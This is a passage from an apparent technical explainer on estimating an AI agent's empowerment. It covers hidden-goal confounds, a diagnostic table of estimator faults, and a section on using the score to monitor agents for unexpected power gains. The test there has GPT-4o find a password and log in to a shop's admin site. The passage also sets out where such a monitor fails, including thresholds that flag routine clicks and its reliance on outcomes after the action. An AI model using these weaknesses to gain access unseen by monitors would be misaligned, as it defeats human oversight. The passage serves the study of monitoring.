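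Even a perfect correlation between the estimate and success would not show that the estimate reflects control, because the agents have goals that the estimator never sees. Suppose two tasks start on the same page. In one, the agent types a note that has no effect and then goes to page A. In the other, it types a different note, which also has no effect, and goes to page B. The note predicts the final page perfectly, so the estimate for that action could approach ln 2 even though the note changed nothing. An agent that pursues its goals more consistently will show this pattern more strongly and also succeed more often, so the hidden goal alone could produce the correlation. A designer can test for this by replacing the agent's action with a randomly chosen one, letting the agent continue, and checking whether later states still depend on the action.

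#### Use in monitoring

Song and colleagues also suggest using EELMA to detect moments when an agent gains unexpected power, without listing those moments in advance. In their test, an agent had to find a password on another page and log in to a shop's administration site. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid entries.

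This is encouraging, but a monitor also has to distinguish logins from ordinary clicks. GPT-4o's average estimate on the unmodified version of the site was 0.455 bits, higher than for a valid login. The two settings may not be comparable, but if they are, a threshold low enough to catch logins would also flag a lot of routine activity. The score also depends on what happens after the action, so a monitor that has to intervene beforehand would need to predict those outcomes, and errors in its predictions would carry over into the score.

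### Matching symptoms to faults

| Symptom | Likely faults | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate stays high when the labels of imagined outcomes are shuffled | Overfitted decoder or critic, or a shifted zero point | Score on held-out outcomes; overfitting disappears, a shifted zero remains |
| Estimate stays high only when the real log is shuffled and the model refitted | Model has memorised noise, or the log is too small to tell | Collect more trials per action from the same states |
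| Corners score as high as open ground | Missing walls, too few skills, or an estimator at its ceiling | Compute exact model empowerment; if it ranks the cells correctly, add skills or enlarge the batch |
| Decoder does well in imagination and badly in reality | Model invents control, or real outcomes are harder to read | Give the real decoder more data and a larger network |
| Decoder does well in reality and badly in imagination | Model ignores the action or blurs its effects | Change only the action given to the model and see whether the prediction changes |
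| Imagination and reality agree at one step but not at five | Errors build up, or the model fails in states reached later | Restart the model from real intermediate states |
| Estimate keeps rising as added noise shrinks | Model predicts too little noise, or the world has almost none | Repeat the same action from the same state and measure the scatter |
| Two identical, independent tasks score the same as one | Estimator ceiling or a weak critic | Enlarge the batch, then the critic |
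| Estimate is high but the agent barely moves | Memorised classifier, or real control too fine to matter | Score the skills on new real outcomes; if they remain distinct, the control is real |
| Estimate tracks success, but random replacement actions don't affect later states | A hidden goal drives both the action and the outcome | Give the estimator the goal as an input; the spurious part should vanish |
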